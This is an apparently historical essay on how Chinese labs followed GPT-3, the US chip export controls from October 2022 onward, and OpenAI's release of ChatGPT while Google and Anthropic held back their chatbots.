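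Baidu had human raters score its model, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and GPT-3 from 0 to 2 on 346 tasks. ERNIE 3.0 Titan averaged 1.66 for coherence and GPT-3 averaged 1.07. On tasks with a correct answer, they averaged 1.09 and 0.72 for accuracy. Sun and colleagues had removed tasks that required knowledge of Chinese history, geography or culture. On a separate set of factual questions, which they translated into English for GPT-3, Baidu's model got 23 per cent right and GPT-3 got 15 per cent. This is modest evidence, because Baidu chose the tasks and reported the scores, but it suggests that a Chinese model was likely better than GPT-3 at working in Chinese by December 2021. That is unsurprising, since GPT-3 was trained on little Chinese text.

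GLM-130B is the first good example of a Chinese model that compares well with GPT-3 in English. It scored 44.8 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against GPT-3's 43.9, and 80.2 per cent against 76.2 on a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Some of its advantage came from its design, which let it read a passage in both directions, while GPT-3 reads only forwards. A forwards-only version of GLM-130B did about as well as GPT-3 on the last-word test. The Tsinghua team also used 5 per cent of the training for examples of tasks with instructions. On a set of 24 varied tasks, GLM-130B scored three times as high as GPT-3 when neither was given any examples, but only 15.1 against 13.2 when both were given three.

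A Chinese lab matched GPT-3's quality in English about 26 months after OpenAI published the model, and in Chinese perhaps 19 months after. By then the best American models were better than GPT-3. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, a month before Tsinghua began training GLM-130B. On the same 24 tasks, given one example of each task, PaLM scored 37.8 and GLM-130B scored 14.9.

Tsinghua's difficulties help to explain the wait. Two years after GPT-3, whose design was public, this leading Chinese university still struggled to get both chips and know-how. The team planned its model in December 2021 and at first could not find any organisation willing to pay for such a large project and then give the result away. It ran tests on whatever machines it could borrow, including three kinds of Chinese processor. More than 30 early attempts failed. In late April 2022 Zhipu AI, a start-up, lent Nvidia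 chips for 60 days to the team, which trained the model until the time ran out. Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua wrote that training a model of this size was quite different from training one a tenth as large.

### Who paid, and whose chips they used

Ding and Xiao's study, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in April 2023, is the broadest survey of these projects. They selected the 26 most significant large models from 2020 to 2022, judged by size and compute, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs. Some of the models work with images or video instead of text.

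They do not calculate how much of the work came from companies, universities and the state, but their list of developers shows that companies took part in 16 of the 26 models, universities in 14 and state-backed research institutes in 13. Many models involved more than one of these groups, while seven had a single company as their only developer. The label "Chinese" is loose, since one model came from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and Peking University, and another from Alibaba and two Canadian institutions.

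The state played a larger part than in the United States, mostly through three new laboratories. Zhejiang's provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded Zhejiang Lab in September 2017, two months after the national AI plan. Peng Cheng Lab opened in Shenzhen in March 2018, and BAAI opened in Beijing that November with backing from the science ministry and the city. Ding and Xiao describe BAAI as apparently China's most ambitious project aimed explicitly at AGI. Previously, the government had usually funded research through grants to individual projects. The new laboratories could build models themselves or supply computing power to others, as Peng Cheng Lab did for Baidu. But the two models that came closest to GPT-3's compute depended on companies. Inspur built Yuan 1.0 alone, and Zhipu AI lent the chips for GLM-130B.

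Most of the chips were American. Ding and Xiao found that Nvidia's V100 and A100 were the most popular, and that only three of the 26 teams explicitly mentioned doing without Nvidia. One of the three models was BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters that ran on a Chinese supercomputer with rather old processors. Another of their examples, ERNIE 3.0 Titan, used V100s as well as Huawei chips. The total may still be right, because their table also lists Zidong Taichu, a Chinese Academy of Sciences model trained on Huawei chips. Chinese chips could handle very large models by 2021, but most developers preferred Nvidia's when they could get them.

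### Were Chinese labs overrated?

Ding and Xiao concluded in April 2023 that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the best Western ones. They relied on parameter counts and scores on standard tests. Parameter counts are weak evidence for the reasons already given, and Ding and Xiao note that developers lost interest in size after DeepMind published its scaling laws in 2022. They also write that PanGu-α and Yuan 1.0 both appeared within a year of GPT-3, but Yuan 1.0 appeared more than 16 months after it. The test scores are better evidence, but many come from small models or image generators. For example, the English version of ERNIE 3.0 set a record on a well-known language test with only 10 billion parameters. This shows that Baidu's researchers were good, but it is weak evidence of who could build the largest models.

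Two months later the same two researchers took a harsher view in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article written with Helen Toner of CSET, who also sat on OpenAI's board at the time. They reported that Chinese researchers they had spoken to put their country's language models at least two or three years behind the best American ones. They argued that Chinese labs relied heavily on research published abroad and on American chips, and that the United States could therefore regulate AI without losing its lead to China.

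The dates support the harsher view. Chinese developers took more than two years to match GPT-3 in English, and by then Google had trained a model with eight times as much compute. Toner, Xiao and Ding were also right that headlines about trillions of parameters misled people.

The best argument for the opposite view is that Chinese labs did well compared with others copying GPT-3. GLM-130B scored almost 13 percentage points higher on MMLU than BigScience's BLOOM. It also beat OPT-175B on the last-word test, although OPT-175B came from Meta, one of the world's richest technology companies. Huawei, Inspur, Baidu and Tsinghua all trained dense models with more than 100 billion parameters within 27 months of GPT-3, and few countries other than the United States had even one group that had done so. A forecaster in 2022 could reasonably have considered China a distant second to OpenAI and Google,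 but the country most likely to catch up.

### What Chinese labs would have built without GPT-3

Chinese companies had much of what they needed to build a model like GPT-3 by themselves. Baidu had been developing its ERNIE language models since 2019, and by 2021 Huawei and Inspur could each use about 2,000 chips to train one model. They seem to have lacked a reason to make a language model a hundred times larger than the ones they had. CPM, the largest Chinese-language model at the end of 2020, used 0.3 per cent of GPT-3's compute. The jump to 207 billion parameters in under five months looks much more like an attempt to reach a known target than the next step in a Chinese programme.

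The papers also refer to GPT-3 directly. Huawei's team wrote that GPT-3 had inspired its choice of design. Tsinghua's team took the width of its network from GPT-3, which it called the pioneer of such models. Inspur and Baidu both presented their models as continuing what OpenAI had started. Alibaba's mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception, because they followed separate work that Google had started. Alibaba might well have built them without GPT-3, but it would still have been following an American example.

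If OpenAI had taken a smaller step in 2020, China's large dense models would probably have been delayed by about as long as GPT-3 itself, between six months and two years. If no foreign lab had built such a model, the delay would have been longer, perhaps by several years, though this is little better than a guess. No Chinese lab was about to build GPT-3 first. An American company that held back in 2020 would have been much more likely to be overtaken by Google or DeepMind than by Baidu or Huawei.

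There is little sign that Chinese models influenced American labs. DeepMind finished training Gopher in the same month that Tsinghua and BAAI released CPM. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG in the same month as Yuan 1.0, so they must have planned it earlier. People at American labs read the Chinese papers. Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, wrote about one of the models in his newsletter, but in the comment that Ding and Xiao quote, he noted that its developers had failed to discuss bias or ethics. Before ChatGPT, no known decision by OpenAI, Google or Anthropic to train a model was a response to a Chinese one. American officials were more worried, and in October 2022 they restricted sales to China of the kind of chip Tsinghua had just used to train GLM-130B.

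## The American chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the US government stopped companies from selling the best AI chips to China without a licence. The government said it wanted to keep the chips from China's armed forces and police. Several officials who designed the policy also believed that more computing power would keep producing better AI, largely because of what OpenAI had shown with GPT-3.

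### What the rule covered

The full text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau handles export licences for the Commerce Department. It now required a licence for each of the following, and planned to refuse most applications:

- Advanced chips going to China, and computers that contain them.
- Goods for any supercomputer in China. The bureau defined this as a system that can carry out at least 100 million billion operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice as many on 32-bit numbers, in a space of no more than about 1,200 cubic metres.
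- Tools for making chips, and anything else meant for Chinese factories that make advanced ones, such as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer.
- Work by Americans that helps such factories, even if the equipment involved is not American.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The bureau therefore also claimed authority over chips that foreign factories make with American software or technology. It restricted a wider range of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu.

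A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, which matters because thousands of chips must work together to train a large model. It also had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 could carry out 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992, and it exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Chinese companies could still buy the older V100, which OpenAI had used for GPT-3, because it scored only 2,000.

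Transformer's list of what the October 2022 rule restricted includes model weights (parameters), which appears to be a mistake. The bureau's explanation of the rule covers chips, computers, tools, and the software and know-how for producing them. Where its technical notes mention weights, the word refers to part of a circuit. The government first controlled the weights of advanced models in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

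### Who designed it

A small group in Joe Biden's White House pushed for the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan names himself, Tarun Chhabra, Chris McGuire, Saif Khan and Teddy Collins. A Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026) adds Jason Matheny, who had run CSET, a Georgetown research group that had been working on proposals for chip controls since Donald Trump's first term. Chhabra had also worked there, and McGuire came from the National Security Commission on AI.

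By the summer of 2021 a cabinet-level committee had approved the group's strategy paper, and a first plan for the controls was ready late that year. The administration argued about the plan for most of 2022. The Treasury objected most loudly. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. Treasury officials expected China to catch up anyway, and feared that a ban would push it to build its own chip industry. Gina Raimondo, whose Commerce Department would have to issue the rule, tended to agree with the Treasury. Chipmakers also lobbied against the controls, and one White House official described Nvidia's efforts as a "scorched-earth campaign".

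Biden sided with his national security staff. One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's military reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 "enabled us to pull the trigger". On 26 August the government privately told Nvidia that it was restricting sales of the A100 and the new H100 chips to China and Russia. The news came out within a week, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, and the full rule followed in October.

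### Weapons, and a belief in scaling

The published reasons for the controls were mainly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. It also mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, so the State Council's 2017 targets helped to justify the American controls five years later.

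The bureau's most specific evidence came from older cases. In 2015, for example, the United States had restricted a Chinese military university that built two supercomputers with American processors, because officials believed the machines served nuclear weapons research. This was a good reason to worry about supercomputers, but the bureau gave no specific example of an AI model that had helped the Chinese army. It justified covering the whole country by arguing that China deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so an American seller can't easily tell where a chip will end up.

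Officials expressed their belief in scaling mainly elsewhere. Buchanan told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the scaling laws and GPT-3 had convinced him and others heading for the White House that computing power was central to AI. He was speaking with hindsight, but he had already argued in Foreign Affairs in the summer of 2020 that Americans should worry less about data and more about computing power. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the group thought that small early restrictions would have large effects later, because AI's abilities would grow quickly with computing power.

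It is less clear how many of the controls' designers expected AGI. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Biden's officials saw the controls as essential for winning a race to AGI, but it interviewed them after ChatGPT had changed expectations. Buchanan says nuclear weapons and code-breaking were enough to justify the policy, without assumptions about AGI. According to Transformer, fear of AGI played some part in 2022 but became much stronger among senior officials after ChatGPT. The designers probably all expected much more powerful AI, and some had AGI in mind. The technical evidence that Buchanan cites came from OpenAI, not from any Chinese laboratory.

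### Chips bought in time, and chips built to fit

The rule could not remove chips already in China. High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that used AI to trade shares, had reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls, for a cluster it began building in 2021. Even at a third of their top speed, that many A100s could have trained GPT-3 in about three and a half days. Yet High-Flyer did not set up DeepSeek, its laboratory for general AI, until 2023. As with Google in 2019, High-Flyer had enough hardware to train a model like GPT-3 but used it for other things.

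Nvidia soon designed new chips for Chinese customers. The rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia kept the A100's computing speed and cut its rate of data exchange to 400 gigabytes a second. It sold the result as the A800 and later made a similar version of the H100, called the H800. Slower connections make it harder to train a model on many chips, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on about 2,000 H800s.

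The US government closed this gap in October 2023 by judging chips on their total performance and performance density (performance divided by chip area) instead of their connection speed. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), it also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries so that Chinese buyers could not order through them. Nvidia responded with the H20. It had only about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but its faster memory made it good at running trained models.

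Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would have used performance density from the start. He would also have restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor that supplies it with data, much earlier than the government did. Another option would have been to ban chip-making tools outright instead of negotiating at length with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make many of them. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said that exports of these tools to China had doubled after the controls began. The government might restrict one factory while a related one across the street could still buy equipment. In September 2025 the government extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on its list, but six weeks later it suspended the change for a year, as Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities*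 (2025) reports.

Chip policy was just as unsteady. Biden's last rule, in January 2025, set limits for nearly the whole world, but Trump's administration never enforced it. The administration restricted Nvidia's H20 chip and then relented. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China during a full quarter of 2025. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) quotes a former official as saying, "Export controls aren't in vogue". In December 2025, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, whose performance score is more than three times the 2022 limit. By then Chinese officials were also discouraging sales. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, citing Reuters, reports that they told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips.

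### Smuggled and rented computing power

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip.) The middle estimate is 660,000, or about a third of the AI computing power in China. Trade records suggest that one smuggling route ran through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

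Other companies got around the controls legally by renting computing power from cloud companies. The government had advised that a cloud company exports nothing when it lets a customer use its computers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds and accounted for much of the data centre boom in Malaysia. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put Chinese companies' total computing power for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

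A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. Anyone who supplies chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s could train GPT-3 in about 12 days, but a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. The rule also covers training a model abroad and then supplying it to a Chinese company (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effects are not yet visible. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury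 and the National Security Council had written the rule, although the Treasury had been the main opponent of strict controls in 2022.

### Huawei's chips and the compute gap

In November 2026 Epoch AI studied Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Its researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, calculated how much heat it could remove, and worked out the site's electricity supply from that. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that they then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the site held about 113,000 of its Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which is 7 per cent of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

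The gap in computing power between the two countries is smaller than the gap between the two sites. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself. By that estimate, China has about a seventh as much as the United States.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how it compares with Nvidia.

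| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations a second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

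Huawei's newest chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its memory compares better, and may offer as much speed per dollar as that of Nvidia's B300. Huawei also makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent, but uses much more electricity for the same work.

The main obstacle to Huawei's chip production is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Much of Huawei's recent output depended on stockpiled or smuggled foreign parts, including processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

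Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, which would provide roughly as much computing power as the whole Horinger site does now. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

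### Did the controls hold China back?

The controls made computing power scarcer in China. Companies would not have paid smugglers or rented chips in Malaysia if Huawei could have supplied what they needed. Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

It is harder to say how much this slowed Chinese models. Chinese labs have stayed closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest, partly through distillation. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would catch up that year, but argued that the American lead in chips would matter more for the economy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until at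 least 2028. If so, the controls still greatly limit China's computing power. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* argues that strict limits make sense only if superhuman AI is close, and that progress had levelled off. The claim about progress now looks wrong, since models improved enormously in 2026.

Chinese engineers already had a reason to save computing power before the controls, which people often credit with making Chinese labs efficient. Alibaba had trained its 10-trillion-parameter model on very little chip time a year before the rule. Scarcity must have strengthened that reason. American labs also want cheaper training, and can copy any method that a Chinese lab publishes.

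The case is stronger for Chinese-made chips. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026) argues that Washington created the industry it meant to hold back, and notes that Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Huawei has gained customers that Nvidia lost, but the controls did not create the industry. The State Council had listed advanced chips as a weakness in 2017, and Huawei trained PanGu-α on its own chips in 2021. Treasury officials were right that a ban would make China try harder to replace American technology. They also feared that China might end up with chips about as good as American ones, but four years later it was still far from that.

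Some critics blame the controls for the AI race. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that officials turned a general worry about AI misuse into a plan to reach AGI first and slow China down. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that Trump's new AI plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance, made it harder to argue for safety measures in China.

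The controls worsened relations with China. The Carnegie Endowment lists them among the three disputes behind the crisis of 2022, along with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to treat chips as a matter of national survival. But they probably did not push China into a race for AGI, because its government would likely have pooled the country's scarce chips for such a race, and it has never done so. The controls may have helped American labs, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand and probably sold American companies some of those it could no longer sell in China.

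### If the Treasury had won the argument

The controls could easily have come at another time. The plan was ready in late 2021, powerful officials opposed it, and a politician's trip to Taiwan helped determine the date. Even if Biden had sided with Yellen against the plan, the government would probably have issued similar controls within a year or so, because ChatGPT soon made AI a priority in Washington.

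That delay would have made little difference to Chinese labs' supply of chips, since they could buy the A800 and H800 until October 2023 anyway. It would have mattered more to Chinese chip factories, giving them another year to buy American tools and hire American engineers. The choice of thresholds was more important than the date. If the American government had limited performance density in 2022, Chinese labs would have lost a year in which they could legally buy chips nearly as good as Nvidia's best, including those DeepSeek used to train the model behind R1.

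## The release of ChatGPT and the chatbots that Google kept back

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, Google had been testing a large chatbot of its own for more than a year, and Anthropic had finished one that summer. OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT determined when millions of people first used the technology and whose version they used, but the technology itself did not depend on that decision.

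### Meena and LaMDA

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who worked on it in the fifth of his time that Google let employees spend on their own ideas. His colleague Noam Shazeer recalled that De Freitas recruited "an army" of helpers who ignored their day jobs (Business Insider, 2023). The team trained the chatbot, called Meena, on 40 billion words of conversation from social media.

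In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) tested Meena by asking judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The team added the second question because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79 per cent, people scored 86, and the best earlier chatbot scored 56. The scores rose steadily as versions of the network got better at predicting the next word, so a larger model would probably talk better still. Google published the paper in January 2020, the same month that OpenAI published its scaling laws.

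The team wanted to let outsiders try Meena, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because they thought Meena fell short of the company's safety and fairness principles, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) publicly gave safety and bias as the reasons for not offering a demonstration.

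Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. According to *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the largest version had 137 billion parameters, and Google trained it on 1,024 chips for 58 days. At the chip speed given in the paper, that comes to about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, slightly more than GPT-3 took. Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation much more than its safety and accuracy. The team therefore paid people to label its replies, trained it on the labels to discard bad ones, and let it look up facts. LaMDA improved on every measure but stayed below human levels on safety and accuracy.

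Google therefore had genuine technical reasons for caution, but it also wanted to protect its reputation and a search business that brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users got it to praise Hitler. In late 2020 the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru said Google had fired her over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied this. De Freitas and Shazeer tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Google ran experiments but offered no public demonstration. In May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA played the dwarf planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Pichai later asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay, without promising a release, and they left at the end of the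 year.

Google may have come close to releasing LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tested it, said Google considered launching a version at its annual conference that month but dropped the idea after his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. If so, one engineer's unusual belief may have kept Google from being first. This is the kind of small change that Levy recommends for a counterfactual, but the story comes from Lemoine, whom Google fired that summer. A May launch might also have been very limited. In August Google let the public try LaMDA, but only through narrow demonstrations, according to ZDNet's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. In one of them, users named a place and LaMDA described it. The blog Kowatek reports that Lemoine also said Google planned a full release at the end of 2022.

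### Character.AI and Claude

De Freitas and Shazeer founded Character.AI, which opened a test version of its chatbots to the public in September 2022. The chatbots logged hundreds of thousands of interactions in three weeks, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. Users could talk to imitations of Albert Einstein or Donald Trump, with a notice that everything the characters said was made up. This warning not to rely on the answers allowed the company to release a model that often got facts wrong. A free public chatbot built on a large language model was therefore available more than two months before ChatGPT, and it caused no panic at Google.

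Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Anthropic* gives the need for more safety testing as the reason the company did not release it then. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2026 podcast reported by NDTV that the company feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He thinks the world probably "gained a few months" from the delay, and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in the consumer market. This account flatters Anthropic, but the company did hold Claude back until March 2023, which it could afford to do because it had just raised $580 million.

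LaMDA and Claude are better evidence of simultaneous invention than the many copies of GPT-3, because both existed before anyone outside OpenAI had seen ChatGPT. The chatbots were not fully independent inventions, since Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3. Still, by the autumn of 2022 at least three companies had a capable general chatbot, and two of them had decided not to give the public free use of theirs.

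### How OpenAI decided

ChatGPT grew out of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on human ratings to follow instructions and released in January 2022. OpenAI used almost the same method for ChatGPT, but added some conversations to the training data. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that the two models scored about the same on standard tests but ChatGPT was easier to use. When ChatGPT was released, software developers had been able to pay for the same basic models for almost a year.

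OpenAI nearly abandoned the project. Greg Brockman told Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, that early testers had not known what to talk to the chatbot about. The company tried building expert chatbots for particular professions instead, but lacked the right data and released the general one almost as a last resort. Brockman later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Schulman remembers the testers as more positive. About 50 friends and relatives of the staff had tried the prototype, and roughly a tenth of them, or about five people, used it every day, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Two of these daily users talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

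The team also argued about when to launch. GPT-4 was already in development, so OpenAI could have waited a few months and launched with a much better model. Some employees wanted something more polished, particularly after Meta withdrew Galactica, a science chatbot that had made up research. Others worried that competitors would release chatbots first. Schulman and Sam Altman wanted to release AI to the public quickly, and two members of the team say Schulman had the deciding vote. Two weeks beforehand, he settled on November 30. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent the time looking for safety problems.

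The company called the result a "low-key research preview", and its employees' forecasts suggest that this was sincere and that they did not think they were starting a race. In an internal poll, most employees guessed that ChatGPT would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users. The Atlantic, as Willison (2023) quotes it, reported a betting pool in which the highest guess for the first week was 100,000. According to The Verge, one person had suggested a million, which colleagues thought wildly optimistic. These forecasts predate the outcome, so they are better evidence of what employees expected than anything the same people said after ChatGPT had made them famous.

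OpenAI's board had no say in the release of ChatGPT. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of the launch from social media, and McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner had said the same in 2024, when she accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years (Fortune, 2024). According to GeekWire, Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but admitted that he probably never emailed its members about this release. Shivon Zilis, another former member, testified in May 2026 that the board voiced "extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT without telling it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis has four children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, but her account is consistent with Toner's and McCauley's. Altman's explanation is plausible,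 because few companies would ask their directors to approve a new way of using an existing model, but it meant the directors had no chance to ask for a delay.

No known account of the decision to release ChatGPT gives China as a reason. The people who built ChatGPT talked to The Verge and Heaven about users, safety, polish and rival companies. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China. Google's and Anthropic's reasons for holding back their chatbots had nothing to do with China either, and the arms race Amodei feared was between AI companies.

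### Users and Google's alarm

Users in Japan overloaded ChatGPT's servers within hours of the launch. It had a million users after five days, a number Facebook took ten months to reach. Estimates of its users by the end of January range from more than 30 million, in The Verge, to 100 million, cited in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). At about that time, Altman told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI could handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. By July 2026 ChatGPT had almost a billion weekly users, according to The Information (2026).

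On the first day, people asked ChatGPT to correct computer code, write recipes and do their homework, tasks that LaMDA's makers had not emphasised. Google had judged Meena and LaMDA mostly by how well they kept up a conversation, while OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions. This may partly explain why ChatGPT became popular so quickly, though Jan Leike, who helped to build it, admitted that OpenAI did not understand the reason.

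Google reportedly declared a "code red". Pichai decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately, and the company's priorities changed within nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Google's top lawyer had to persuade the executives who reviewed new technology to give up their usual caution. Google announced its chatbot Bard, which used some of the technology behind LaMDA, in February 2023 and released it in March. Both Bard and the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine made factual mistakes in their first demonstrations, so the worries that had led Google to hold LaMDA back were reasonable. Google's technology had barely changed in those weeks, but the company now saw more danger in waiting than in embarrassing itself. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the competition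 that followed a "race to the bottom".

### Microsoft's $10 billion

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI. It would receive 75 per cent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its total investment of $13 billion, and then 49 per cent until it had made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors competed to buy shares from OpenAI's employees in a sale that reportedly valued the company at $29 billion. ChatGPT may not account for all of this investment.

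But much of it was already on the way. Microsoft had followed its 2019 investment with a second deal in March 2021, for up to $2 billion, which it kept secret for almost two years. The two companies began negotiating the $10 billion in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was ready. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in notes from that year that the goal people at the company mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told the staff that Microsoft needed to see this figure to justify its next investment.

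OpenAI missed the target badly. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, against expenses of about $545 million. (Kahn gives the loss as $544.5 million, but that is the total of the expenses, and the loss after revenue would have been about $515 million.) Microsoft invested anyway. Either ChatGPT saved the deal, or Microsoft had never treated the target as a strict condition. The second seems more likely for most of the money, because Microsoft was already building products on OpenAI's models and had a large stake to protect. But without ChatGPT, Nadella would have had a strong argument for paying less or demanding better terms. Kahn notes that a cynic might link the launch to the fundraising. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence, and its employees' low forecasts support that.

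The evidence of earlier plans applies mainly to OpenAI. Anthropic had also raised a large sum before ChatGPT, but from people with an unusual interest in AI risk. Ordinary investors, and companies that had never planned to build a language model, had much less reason to hurry until they saw how many people wanted to use one.

### The reaction in China

Chinese companies reacted as quickly as Google. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023, the month Google released Bard, and Alibaba soon followed with its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen. Within a year China had more than 100 large language models, according to Che in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT took the AI world by storm a year ago*. ChatGPT started this race inside China, though fear of China had played no part in its launch.

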